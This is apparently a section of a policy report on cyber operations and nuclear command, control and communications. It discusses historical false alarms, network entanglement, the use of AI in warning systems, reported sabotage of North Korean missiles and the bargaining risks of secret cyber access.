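Foreign governments see a biased sample of cyber operations, because officials announce the ones that worked and have no reason to mention the ones that failed. Lawfare calls Trump's public claim of credit for the Caracas blackout unprecedented. Such claims may make American hackers look more capable than they are, which could discourage some opponents but could also lead a government to overrate its own hackers.

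Erica Lonergan, who wrote the 2021 paper with Montgomery under the name Borghard, told The Record that Venezuela and Iran were ideal cases for using cyber operations to support conventional forces, but she would not generalise from them to a conflict with China. China has a large cyber force and a domestic security industry, so its planners could reasonably expect their networks to hold up better than Venezuela's, though they would be unwise to assume those networks are safe. The June 2025 attack reportedly succeeded through one weak device connected to a fortified site, and a larger military has more devices to check.

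China may also see an opportunity. General Joshua Rudd, the head of Cyber Command, writes that Chinese operators are trying to embed themselves in American infrastructure and prepare attacks for a crisis (Rudd (2026), in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*). Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's top cyber policy official, told the Senate committee that such intrusions are partly meant to disrupt military deployments. If China attacked Taiwan, delaying American ships and aircraft for days could matter more than blinding a radar for an hour. But the disruption would have to last while the United States repaired its systems and rerouted supplies. The US Army used one form of rerouting before the Iran war, when it moved network services for its Middle East headquarters to another region (Lawrence (2026), in *Before Iran war, Army NETCOM transferred network and C2 services between theaters*).

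Russia has a more immediate need to know what disabled Venezuela's air defences, because they reportedly included Russian equipment. If hackers exploited a flaw in that equipment, Russia's own batteries might share it, but if the cause was jamming, bombs or poor maintenance, Russia would waste time looking for one. The United States has not said how the equipment was disabled, so Russia can't be sure which problem to fix. That uncertainty may be more useful to Washington than publicising the method would be.

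Ukraine's experience is somewhat reassuring for Taiwan, because the Ukrainian army kept its land lines when it lost a satellite service. An invader has to cross the strait and then supply its troops for weeks, so Taiwan can tolerate some network failures if it has enough independent networks for its forces to still find and hit ships after the first day. The damage in Caracas shows that some of this protection has to be physical, since cybersecurity does not protect transformers from gunfire. Taiwan's leaders would also be safer if traffic cameras and bodyguards' phones did not reveal their routines.

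Troops can also prepare to fight without orders. The Soufan Center (2026) describes Iran's "mosaic" defence, which spreads authority so that units can continue fighting after losing their leaders. Iranian forces kept firing after Khamenei's death. Taiwan could switch off its main networks during public exercises and let foreign observers watch, to show a potential invader that its army can fight without them. As with jammed drones, it would also need a way to tell units that are cut off about a ceasefire.

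## Nuclear warning, command and communications

A conventional army can prepare its units to fight without orders, as Iran's did. If nuclear forces did the same, an officer who lost contact with the capital could start a nuclear war. Nuclear states therefore keep launch orders under tight control, which makes them dependent on the network that carries the orders. The American network consists of about 250 separate systems added over several decades.

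### From sensor to weapon

If a country fired missiles at the United States, infrared satellites would detect the heat of the rocket motors within minutes. Radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain would then track the missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the warning system relies on "two independent information sources using different physical principles". A natural heat source may look like a launch to a satellite, but it will not produce a missile's radar echo.

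The data go to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America, and to other command posts. If a threat looks possible, duty officers hold a conference and bring in more senior people as the evidence grows, up to the president. Only the president can order a nuclear launch. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes how the order would then reach missile silos, bombers and submarines over land lines, undersea cables, hardened satellites and relay aircraft. All of this has to happen in minutes, because a land-based missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to arrive and one from a submarine may take much less.

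The network must meet two requirements, which planners call "always/never". An order from the president must always get through, even during a nuclear attack, and no weapon may ever be launched or detonated without one. These aims conflict. Suppose three independent links run to a missile crew. Each link has a one-in-ten chance of losing a genuine order during an attack, and a one-in-10,000 chance of delivering a convincing false order during any crisis. The table shows how the risks depend on the crew's rule for accepting orders.

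| The crew acts if the order arrives on | Chance of missing a genuine order | Chance of accepting a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one link | 0.1% | 3 in 10,000 |
| At least two links | 2.8% | 3 in 100 million |
| All three links | 27% | 1 in a trillion |

Requiring two links is a reasonable compromise only if the links are independent. If all three ran the same software, an attacker who learned to forge an order on one could forge it on the others, and the chance of a false order would return to about one in 10,000 under every rule.

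The Soviet Union accepted more risk of a false launch to guarantee retaliation. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes Perimeter, a semi-automatic system from the 1980s. Under set conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with political and military leaders, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to missiles in their silos. An enemy that cut Moscow's communications in a conventional war could have unintentionally met one of those conditions.

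### Two false alarms

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's displays showed a large Soviet missile attack. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not on board. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, crews of land-based missiles went on their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Six minutes later, satellites had still not confirmed a launch, and leaders decided against retaliation.

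GAO's *NORAD’s Missile Warning System* (1981) found that data from a test scenario had entered the computers that handled live warnings. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive calls this a distortion. NORAD was testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation somehow reached the regular warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. NORAD then spent $16 million on a separate test site to avoid testing software on the live system.

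Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Carter that the false alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and respond with one of their own, until each side was reacting to the other. An official could only say that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

A faulty 46-cent chip caused the next alarms. NORAD tested its lines to other command posts by constantly sending them messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly replaced some zeros with twos. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, who investigated the alarms for the Senate, explain in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) that NORAD had no display of what it was transmitting, so its officers could not see the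 error.

In the early hours of June 3, 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. NORAD told the command that it had no sign of a launch, but the duty controller still sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared and the crews shut the engines down. The same display then gave a false warning of land-based missiles, and another at the Pentagon gave a false warning of submarine-launched missiles. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off during the alert, which lasted 33 minutes.

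Officers soon concluded that the data were wrong because the satellites and radars showed nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the figures differed between command posts. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (russianforces.org, 2023) finds no good reason for the alert to have lasted so long. NORAD had reported "all clear" about three minutes after the first false reading. The same fault returned on June 6 while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and bomber crews started their engines again.

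Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had never been close to nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the data and prevented any irreversible step. GAO wrote that the false warnings had nearly caused an international crisis. Both judgments are plausible, since an alert that American officers know to be false can still alarm a foreign government that detects only the bombers' preparations.

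### Fifty missiles out of contact

On October 23, 2010, a launch control centre at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost communication with 50 nuclear missiles, one-ninth of the American land-based force, for about 45 minutes. *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (Los Angeles Times, 2010) reports that the fault was in the underground cable system between the control centres and the silos, and that officials saw no sign of hacking. *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) quotes an Air Force spokesman who blamed a control centre that apparently "didn't wait to take its turn". DefenceTalk adds that investigators suspected a faulty circuit board, and that the same type of part had failed at two other missile control centres in the late 1990s.

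The Air Force told the Associated Press (2010) that it never lost the ability to launch the missiles. As a backup, the E-6B relay aircraft carries equipment that can launch land-based missiles from the air. But John Noonan, a former missile officer, called losing contact with 50 missiles at once "a big deal" at a panel discussion reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine. He said that in 300 day-long shifts he had seen contact with a single missile fail only three or four times.

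The outage probably did not weaken deterrence, because an attacker would still have faced 400 other land-based missiles, along with submarines and bombers. The repeated failure of one type of part is more worrying. An enemy that could trigger such a fault at every control centre would be exploiting the kind of shared flaw that could ground a drone fleet.

Official reliability figures may not capture such risks. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines how Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, estimates whether its weapons and command procedures will work. Hayes argues that its methods may give commanders false confidence that they could control nuclear operations while under attack.

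### How far to trust a warning

NORAD officials told Hart and Goldwater that equipment faults produced false information two or three times a year. At 2.5 times a year, a false warning appears on about one day in 146. If a government puts the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day at one in 100,000, a warning has only about a 0.15 percent chance of being real, even if a real attack would always trigger one. If the government raises the daily chance of an attack to one in 100 during a severe crisis, the same warning is about 60 percent likely to be real.

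The independent sensors are therefore most valuable in a crisis. If they miss only one real attack in 100 and they detect nothing, the probability of a real attack falls from 60 percent to about 1.5 percent. The officers who handled the June 1980 false alarm could check independent sensors, and they were not in a severe crisis. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argues that the outcome could have been worse if the false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension.

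### How the shape of a network affects the danger

Researchers disagree about whether cyber attacks make nuclear war more likely. Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, argues in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (2026) that researchers have neglected the structure of the networks under attack. A network consists of nodes, such as sensors and command posts, and the links between them. If it has many small nodes and several paths between them, as the internet does, it can keep working after losing many nodes at random. A network that depends on a few large hubs can collapse after losing one or two. States still choose hubs because hubs are efficient and make it easier to control who can issue an order.

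Schneider also asks whether the nuclear network is separate from conventional ones, and she predicts a different main danger for each combination of answers. Sharing sensors, links or platforms between nuclear and conventional missions is called entanglement.

| | Few large hubs, few paths | Many small nodes, many paths |
|---|---|---|
| Shared with conventional forces | Inadvertent escalation | Accidental nuclear use |
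| Separate from conventional forces | Deliberate nuclear attack | Safest, but slowest and most expensive |

With a few separate hubs, an attacker knows what it is hitting and can expect a large and lasting effect, so it may attack deliberately in the hope of preventing retaliation. In the earlier nuclear model, the attacker had to be able to stop retaliation more than 99 percent of the time. If every launch order passes through one hub, the attacker needs a chance of just over 99 percent of disabling that hub. If any of four independent command posts can send the order, the attacker needs a chance of about 99.75 percent against each. With a 90 percent chance against each post, it would disable all four only about 66 percent of the time.

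Inadvertent escalation results from deliberate acts whose nuclear consequences nobody intended. If conventional and nuclear forces share a few hubs, an enemy fighting a conventional war has a good reason to attack them. The victim may then lose its nuclear warning or think a nuclear attack is coming.

Using many small shared nodes makes each one a less attractive target. But nobody fully understands how they all interact, so an attack or a fault may have effects that neither side expects. Schneider thinks the main danger here is accidental use, for example after operators misunderstand an order or a safety mechanism fails. The 1979 alarm suggests that such surprises can happen without a dense network, because a test in one central hub put forces on alert.

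A network of many small nodes used only for nuclear missions is hard to destroy and unlikely to become a target in a conventional war. Few states would want to pay for one, and having so many nodes makes it harder to keep tight control over launch orders.

Schneider derives these predictions from network theory and does not test them on a set of cases. Such a test would be difficult because states keep much of their nuclear networks secret and no cyber attack is known to have led to nuclear use. Her scheme is most useful for comparing the parts of one country's network, which can have quite different structures.

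### Sensors, weapons and command posts

American nuclear warning once depended on a few satellites that rarely had conventional missions. An attack on them would have been devastating, but it was unlikely to happen by mistake. Today many kinds of sensor contribute data, and many serve both nuclear and conventional missions. Disabling one has little effect, and disabling many would require a separate method for each type. Computers can also compare readings across sensors and discard those that do not fit.

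The weak point has moved to the centres that process the data. Schneider sees these as shared hubs that an enemy might be tempted to attack, either in a conventional war or to prepare for a nuclear first strike. But keeping a centre out of action is hard, because it should have generators or other backups if an attacker cuts the power or cooling. The disruption would be short, so it would mainly help an attacker that was ready to strike at once.

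Falling budgets and arms-control treaties shrank nuclear arsenals after the Cold War, so each remaining bomber or submarine matters more. States often give expensive bombers conventional missions too, so an enemy might attack a bomber for its conventional role and destroy part of the nuclear force. Having different kinds of delivery systems gives some protection, since a flaw in a bomber's navigation system will not disable a submarine. Schneider's worst case is a flaw in a component that many weapons share, such as a chip, because it could persuade an attacker that retaliation would fail. Planting such a flaw would take years of work in the supply chain.

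Command posts are the scarcest nodes in the network, and they have few links. This is partly deliberate, because letting many people order a launch would make the network more robust but unauthorised use more likely. Schneider considers command posts the hardest targets to reach and the most dangerous to lose. Cables on home territory are the most secure links because an attacker needs physical access, but they cannot connect to a moving aircraft or submarine. Satellite ground stations are fixed, so their signals are easier to interfere with than those of moving aircraft.

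### Why false data may be worse than a broken link

Schneider considers attacks on the trustworthiness of data the greatest danger, because they are more feasible than destroying a hub and could still lead to nuclear use. The American failures support part of her argument. In 2010 the crew knew it had lost contact with its missiles, and others could isolate the fault and inspect the silos. In 1980 the links worked but delivered false numbers, and bomber crews started their engines.

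A forged attack would presumably be harder to spot than the errors a broken chip produced in 1980, when officers noticed that the numbers made no sense and differed between command posts. The attacker would try to make the numbers consistent and, if possible, alter the independent sensors' readings as well. In the earlier example, a forged radar track would remove the evidence that lowered the probability of a real attack from 60 to 1.5 percent.

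False data can also hide an attack. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers who recognised the errors could have dealt with a real attack that began just after a burst of stray data. Officers who saw a false warning every night for a week might reasonably ignore the next one. Schneider adds that operators who find one manipulated reading may stop trusting the rest of the system, including accurate readings that would calm them. A broken link, by contrast, does not make the other links less credible.

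There are two reasons to doubt this. Schneider notes that people have so far responded very cautiously to nuclear false alarms, including those of 1979 and 1980. (The section on wargames describes how players react to cyber attacks in simulated crises.) A broken link is also not always the lesser danger. In the middle of a war, the sudden loss of several warning satellites could look like the start of a nuclear attack, and a government that can no longer see an attack coming may feel pressure to disperse its weapons or give field commanders authority to use them.

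### Satellites with two jobs

James Acton, a nuclear security expert whom Schneider quotes, developed the best-known argument about entanglement. He argues that in a conventional war between the United States and Russia or China, each side would have strong incentives to attack the other's communications and sensors. If some of these also serve nuclear forces, the war could gradually degrade one or both nuclear command systems without either side intending it. Acton stresses that Chinese or Russian attacks on American systems could cause escalation, as could American attacks on theirs.

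The Advanced Extremely High Frequency satellites, which would carry the president's orders in a nuclear war, also serve conventional forces. The Congressional Research Service reports that Pentagon officials have discussed integrating nuclear and conventional command systems, and have said that an attack on nuclear command assets would be highly escalatory. That warning can only restrain an enemy that knows which assets are part of nuclear command. An enemy could easily be mistaken, since even the Pentagon struggled to map the connections between its own weapons.

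Entanglement can also make an attack on a warning satellite less alarming, because the victim has a non-nuclear explanation for it. Suppose a government at war thinks there is a 2 percent chance that its enemy is preparing a nuclear first strike, and that an enemy preparing one would certainly disable the government's warning satellite first. If the satellite has only a nuclear mission, an enemy fighting a conventional war might attack it just one time in 100, so its loss raises the estimated chance of a first strike from 2 to 67 percent. If the satellite also guides conventional weapons, an enemy fighting a conventional war might attack it half the time, so its loss raises the estimate to only about 4 percent.

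Using the same satellites for nuclear and conventional missions thus makes an attack on them much more likely but less alarming when it comes. The victim loses its satellite either way. Whether this entanglement makes nuclear war more likely therefore depends on whether a government is more afraid of what its enemy intends than of losing its ability to detect an attack, and on how much warning capability it has left.

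Others argue that shared networks encourage restraint. Schneider writes that Jon Lindsay and the political scientist Joseph Nye suggest attackers have reason to hold back when civilian and military targets depend on each other, because they may fear harming systems they use themselves or causing damage they cannot limit. Redundancy also encourages restraint, because an enemy gains little from disabling one of many satellites. Schneider also cites studies of past cyber operations, surveys and wargames in which cyber attacks did not lead to more violence.

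This reply is strongest for networks with many nodes and weaker where a few hubs carry both conventional and nuclear traffic, since disabling one hub could help an enemy win a conventional battle. The evidence of restraint also comes largely from operations that did not touch nuclear command. Russia attacked Viasat despite the risk of disrupting NATO countries, which suggests that such restraint may not be reliable.

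### Replacing the old network

The network last received a major upgrade in the 1980s. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that running and modernising it would cost $154 billion over ten years. New infrared satellites will replace the current ones, but Cortino and Murphy report that the first launch slipped to 2026. The Space Force is also developing hardened communications satellites. A converted Boeing 747, the E-4C, is due to become the president's airborne command post in the mid to late 2030s.

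The E-6B, a backup aircraft that relays orders to submarines and can launch land-based missiles, also needs replacing. A new aircraft, the E-130J, will take over the submarine role but not the missile role. In December 2025 the Air Force was still consulting industry about a replacement for the missile role.

Digital equipment is faster and can reroute messages around damage, but it also makes the network more like the systems that red teams routinely break into. Cortino and Murphy warn that the new communications rely on internet-like networks and digital services that may not have been proven in all the conditions of a nuclear war. During the long changeover, old and new equipment will have to work together, which creates more connections for an intruder to exploit. Congress requires an annual assessment of the network's resilience to cyber attack and ordered an independent review of risks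 that could lead to unauthorised or inadvertent nuclear use.

The Pentagon has also sought to use commercial systems. Commercial satellites could add many new paths, making a network harder to destroy. They also carry ordinary military and civilian traffic, so in Schneider's scheme they reduce the temptation to attack deliberately but increase the risk of accidents. An enemy that disabled a commercial service to hamper an army might unknowingly cut a nuclear link. The Starlink outages and speed limits show that a supplier can also disrupt service by mistake or by choice, so nuclear orders should never depend on one commercial network.

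### AI in warning and decisions

The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* reports that Air Force and Space Force officials want AI to speed up decisions and help orders arrive quickly and securely. AI could also process intelligence and manage maintenance. In September 2025 a general at U.S. Strategic Command said modernisation would include machine learning and AI to aid operators. Salem's *STRATCOM* reports that Admiral Richard Correll, who now heads the command, has also described integrating AI and autonomous systems as part of modernisation.

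General Anthony Cotton, Correll's predecessor, said in 2024 that AI could give leaders more "decision space", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*. The idea is attractive because hypersonic missiles, which fly fast and manoeuvre, may be harder to track and leave leaders less time to respond. If AI cut the time analysts need to assess a warning from six minutes to two, the president would have four more minutes to consult and to wait for better evidence.

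Officials also say what AI will not do. They told The War Zone that a machine alone will never be in a position to decide to use nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear policy review promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. In the defence authorization act for 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks that an order is genuine and the need for human action to carry it out. (A later section covers international pledges of human control.)

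These promises rule out a machine that launches missiles by itself, but they do not prevent people from acting on a machine's mistake. In June 1980, humans were involved at every step. Officers at Strategic Air Command had direct data from satellites and radars that showed no attack, yet they sent crews to their bombers because of a number on another display. The russianforces.org reconstruction suggests imagining an AI assessment in place of that number. A call to NORAD might not establish whether the warning was real if nobody there knew how the software had produced the assessment.

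AI could make warning more robust. Schneider expects it to help maintain a picture of events when some sensors have failed, and to identify data that conflict with the rest. An enemy would then have to deceive many sensors consistently instead of one. Software might also have detected in 1980 that the missile counts did not match any sensor, though NORAD dealt with that fault more simply, by checking each message before transmission and no longer using the attack-warning format for line tests.

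If AI made warning systems more reliable, officers would be right to trust them more, but they would also be readier to believe a warning that an enemy had forged. Suppose AI reduced false warnings from 2.5 a year to one every four years. In the crisis described earlier, where the chance of a real attack is one in 100, a warning would then be about 94 percent likely to be real, up from 60 percent.

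Software that merges satellite and radar data into one assessment could also remove the benefit of independent sensors. An officer sees a single answer, and an error or an intruder in the software can affect both sources at once. As with target recognition, even the developers may be unable to explain the answer, and they have no real nuclear missile attacks to test the software on. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* recommends common tests for AI in nuclear systems, covering false statements that a model invents, how people use its output, and information security.

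The risk from AI depends largely on its role in the network. People have time to correct mistakes in maintenance scheduling, but they have less time when software is assessing an attack in progress. That software should show the original satellite and radar readings beside its conclusion, and officers should practise disagreeing with it. Strategic Air Command adopted a similar rule after June 1980. Its duty officer had been instructed to alert the bombers at any sign of an attack. Under the new rule, the officer usually had to compare NORAD's figures with the direct sensor data first.

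## Reported sabotage of North Korean missiles and the problem of secret access

The American failures of 1979, 1980 and 2010 were accidents. In March 2017, journalists reported that the United States had spent three years trying to sabotage North Korea's missile tests. Even the Americans involved could rarely tell whether they had succeeded. But the reports gave North Korea reason to doubt its missiles, and a nuclear state can respond to such doubts in dangerous ways.

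### What the reports said

According to The New York Times' *Trump inherits a secret cyberwar against North Korean missile program* (2017), President Obama ordered the Pentagon in early 2014 to step up cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile tests. He had lost faith in interceptors, which try to hit a missile in flight and had failed in 56 percent of their own tests. The Pentagon calls such attacks "left of launch" because they begin before the missile reaches the launch pad or just as it lifts off.

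The reporters interviewed officials from two administrations and agreed to withhold technical details. Part of the story had been public since 2013, when General Martin Dempsey, then the top US military officer, announced that cyberwarfare and electronic attack would support missile defence. A map in his policy paper showed a North Korean missile flying towards the United States. Bob Woodward's book *Fear*, quoted by the Stimson Center, later described attacks on the command, telemetry and guidance systems of missiles under test, but said "their success rate was mixed".

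The main evidence that the attacks worked was the test record of the Musudan, a truck-carried missile with the range to hit the American base on Guam. North Korea tested it eight times in 2016 and succeeded once. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hand of U.S. leaves N. Korea’s missile program shaken* adds that countries usually have fewer failures as their engineers gain experience, but that North Korea's failures multiplied after it had built reliable missiles for decades.

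### Whether the failures prove sabotage

Lewis (2017) argued in *Is the United States Really Blowing Up North Korea’s Missiles?* that the missiles were failing because North Korea was developing so many new ones. Of the 66 missiles launched since the start of 2014, 51 had succeeded. At least 12 of the 15 failures involved four systems that North Korea had never tested before. The older Scud and Nodong missiles, which North Korea would use against American forces in South Korea and Japan, worked well. Lewis also pointed out that the Redstone, an early American rocket that engineers later nicknamed "Old Reliable", had failed in nine of its first ten launches.

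The Musudan's test record looks more or less suspicious depending on which missile it is compared with. The National Interest's *Is the Pentagon Hacking North Korea's Missiles?* gives a failure rate of 13 percent for the Soviet missile from which North Korea developed the Musudan. At that rate, the chance of seven or more failures in eight tests is about four in a million. At the early Redstone's failure rate of 90 percent, the chance is about 80 percent. The Redstone is the better comparison because the Musudan was also a new missile, although North Korea started from a proven design.

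The eight tests were not independent either. A team that relaunches before finding a fault will probably see the same failure again. The Lowy Institute's *North Korea's missile tests keep failing, and the reason is politics* (2016) attributed the Musudan's failures to politics months before anyone reported sabotage.

Investigators could hardly determine whether sabotage had caused the failures, because the missiles broke up and fell into the sea. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reports that even staff at Cyber Command and the National Security Agency found it nearly impossible to tell whether they had caused a given failure. John Schilling, an expert on North Korean missiles, had seen no sign of a cyber attack and thought North Korea's imported parts would be an easier target. The Times reported that the Bush administration had tried to plant defective parts in that supply chain. Agencies that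 want money for cyber weapons also have a reason to take credit for failures caused by manufacturing faults such as bad welding.

The United States very probably tried to sabotage the tests, but no public evidence ties a cyber attack to any particular failure. Even a successful campaign against tests would be weak evidence that sabotage would work in a war, because a test involves one missile, while in a war North Korea could fire many from mobile launchers scattered around the country. C4ISRNET's *Behind the White House's plan to be more aggressive in cyberspace* (2018) describes a White House meeting in late 2017 at which some of President Trump's advisers complained that the National Security Agency could not digitally deter North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un.

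Sabotage did not stop the arsenal from growing. In 2016, Gartzke and Lindsay wrote that North Korea had about a dozen bombs and no meaningful way to deliver them. Han (2026), in *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine*, puts the total at 60 to 100 weapons, with enough new material for 7 to 18 more each year. North Korea was still testing ballistic missiles in October 2026.

### Why access has to stay hidden

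A government can deter an invasion by showing the enemy its tanks, which remain useful in battle after the enemy has seen them. Nuclear missiles lose even less of their effectiveness when an enemy learns about them, because the enemy has no reliable way to stop them. The Soviet Union paraded its missiles through Red Square and let American satellites photograph its bases. Gartzke and Lindsay argue that this openness helped keep the peace, because both superpowers could see roughly how much they would lose in a war.

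Cyber access works only while the target does not know about it. An intruder that describes its access in enough detail to be believed also tells the target what to repair. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem, because a target that knows about a flaw cannot credibly promise to leave it open. They compare it to Japan's position before Pearl Harbor, when Japan could not use its planned attack as a threat because the United States would have dispersed its fleet. Stuxnet, the malware that the United States and Israel used against Iran's uranium centrifuges, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but engineers patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery.

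A small example shows how this can cause a war. Two states are dividing a prize worth 1, such as a disputed territory. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, and the war costs each state 0.1. The target thinks it has a 0.5 chance of winning, so it values war at 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and will concede at most 0.6 of the prize. Its opponent has secret access to the target's weapons and puts its own chance of winning at 0.8. The opponent values war at 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 and demands at least that much, so no peaceful division satisfies both.

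A deal is possible only if the two states' estimates of the opponent's chance of winning differ by no more than the total cost of the war. Here that cost is 0.2, and secret access makes the estimates differ by 0.3, so no deal is possible. If the opponent reveals its access and the target closes it, both estimates return to 0.5 and a deal is possible again, but the opponent loses its advantage.

| Situation | Least the opponent accepts | Most the target concedes | Is a deal possible? |
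|---|---|---|---|
| No access, or access revealed and closed | 0.4 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Secret access | 0.7 | 0.6 | No |
| Access revealed, but too hard to close in time | 0.7 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Secret access that the target thinks 50% likely | 0.7 | 0.75 | Yes |

Some access is hard to close quickly, for example if the intruder has hidden devices inside hardware. The intruder could then reveal the access and demand concessions while the advantage lasts. Gartzke and Lindsay warn that the target may go back on such a deal as soon as it has repaired its systems. It may also use its weapons before it loses them. Even if the target repairs everything in time, it has learned that the intruder was preparing to disarm it, which makes the next crisis worse.

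### Doubt, decay and the cost of nuclear war

The opponent in the example is certain that its access will work. If it instead thinks the access has a probability q of working, it puts its chance of winning at 0.5 + 0.3q and demands at least 0.4 + 0.3q. It can therefore still accept the 0.6 on offer if q is two-thirds or less.

Those doubts grow with time. Suppose that each month there is a 10 percent chance that an update or a new piece of equipment closes the access without the intruder noticing. An intruder that was certain at the start would be only about 66 percent sure after four months, and peace would be possible again. But an intruder that has just checked its access, and expects to lose it soon, has a reason to fight now. Lindsay adds that access fades faster once a war begins, because the target's systems suffer damage and its forces switch to equipment and settings that they have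 kept in reserve. He also lists overconfidence about the access as a danger. (The next section describes an experiment on this.)

The example also assumes that war would do little damage. As the first section's model showed, an attack on a nuclear state would be worthwhile only if access prevented retaliation almost every time. Lindsay expects a state that breaks into nuclear command systems to want other ways of destroying the weapons in case the operation fails.

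Gartzke and Lindsay's argument partly holds despite this objection, because leaders in a nuclear crisis rarely choose directly between war and peace. They take steps that raise the risk of war and expect the other side to back down first. A state with secret access will go further than it would without it, and its target will go further than it would if it knew about the access. A nuclear war could therefore start even if neither side wants one. An ally of the target may also take risks because it believes the target's nuclear weapons still protect it.

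Gartzke and Lindsay considered the United States and North Korea an especially dangerous pair. The United States has the skill to penetrate North Korean systems and a strong incentive to limit the damage a small arsenal could do, while North Korea may risk war relying on weapons that no longer work. North Korea's arsenal has grown since 2016, which should reduce this danger somewhat because an intruder now has to disable several times as many weapons. Lindsay stresses that nuclear war remains very unlikely in all of his scenarios.

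### What vague hints can do

A government might try to benefit from its secret access by hinting that it has some, without revealing the details. In the bargaining example, a target that believes its opponent has access with probability h will concede up to 0.6 + 0.3h. If h is at least one-third, the target will concede the 0.7 its opponent demands, and the two can avoid war. The hint doesn't need to identify the compromised system, so the target may be unable to fix the flaw. Press reports about sabotaged missiles could serve as such a hint to a leader planning an attack.

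However, a state with no access at all could easily make the same hints, and would gain by doing so. Gartzke and Lindsay therefore argue that the target cannot tell a vague threat from a bluff. They allow that a general reputation for skill may discourage challenges, and think the United States probably gained some of that reputation from the exposure of Stuxnet, although it never intended the exposure.

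Hints of sabotage also prompt the target to look for intruders. Kim reportedly ordered an investigation into American sabotage in the autumn of 2016, after the last Musudan failure, and a hunt for spies followed. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reports that North Korea's cyber defences improved. Experts quoted in The Hill's *US unlikely to have been behind botched North Korean missile launch* said that a failure in April 2017 probably had internal causes, but Kim could not be sure of that. A leader may remain just as worried after a search that finds nothing.

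A worried leader may strike first rather than make concessions. Schneider, in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, notes an argument that a new nuclear state such as North Korea would need little prompting to do so if it feared losing control of its weapons. Other researchers think that uncertainty about cyber attacks encourages restraint. Both effects are plausible, and which one prevails probably depends on what the leader fears. A leader who doubts that the missiles will fly has less reason to start a war, but one who expects to be cut off from working missiles has a reason to fire them early or let others fire them.

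### North Korea's 2022 nuclear law

On September 8, 2022, North Korea's parliament adopted a law on nuclear forces that replaced one from 2013. CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* lists the law's five conditions for using nuclear weapons. One is an actual or imminent attack, nuclear or non-nuclear, on the leadership or the nuclear command. Another is an operational need to seize the initiative in a war.

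The law gives Kim sole authority over nuclear weapons. But if an enemy attack endangers the command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* interprets this as a warning against a "decapitation strike" to kill the leadership, which South Korea and the United States have simulated in exercises. Even an "automatic" launch could leave the decision to a person. In The Business Standard's *Kim Jong Un's 'decapitation' fears shine through*, the nuclear analyst Ankit Panda suggests that a senior official might authorise the strike if Kim were dead.

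The constitution North Korea adopted in 2026 makes delegation more explicit. Article 89 lets Kim delegate the use of nuclear weapons to the command that runs them. According to 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026), this is most likely a public statement of plans that had existed for years. Cole (2026) reports in *North Korea drops new constitution* that North Korea put the text online itself in November.

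None of these sources attributes the law to the sabotage reports, and fear of an attack on Kim is enough to explain it. But if officers may fire without Kim, an intruder gains much less by cutting his communications and is less tempted to try. North Korea also had good reason to publish the rule, because a plan for automatic retaliation deters only enemies who know about it.

APLN's *Comparing North Korea’s Nuclear Forces Policy Laws* warns that the automatic-strike clause greatly increases the danger of accident and miscalculation. The quoted clause refers to "an attack by hostile forces" without specifying whether a cyber attack counts. An officer who loses contact with Pyongyang during a crisis may have to decide whether the cause is a physical attack, a cyber attack or an equipment fault. When a fault cut crews off from 50 American missiles in 2010, the crews had no authority to treat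 the loss of contact as a reason to fire.

Spying could cause the same alarm. Lindsay points out that intruders break into a nuclear command network by the same methods whether they want only to watch it or to disable it, and the owner cannot easily tell which they intend. If North Korea discovered American software in its command links during a crisis, it might conclude that the attack described in its law had begun. Planting defective parts in missile factories carries less of this risk, because Kim could still reach his commanders.

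## Wargames on hacked nuclear forces

Researchers have almost no real cases of how leaders react to a cyber attack on their nuclear forces, so some run wargames. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports the results of one that 580 volunteers played in 115 teams between 2018 and 2020.

### Two crises and four kinds of team

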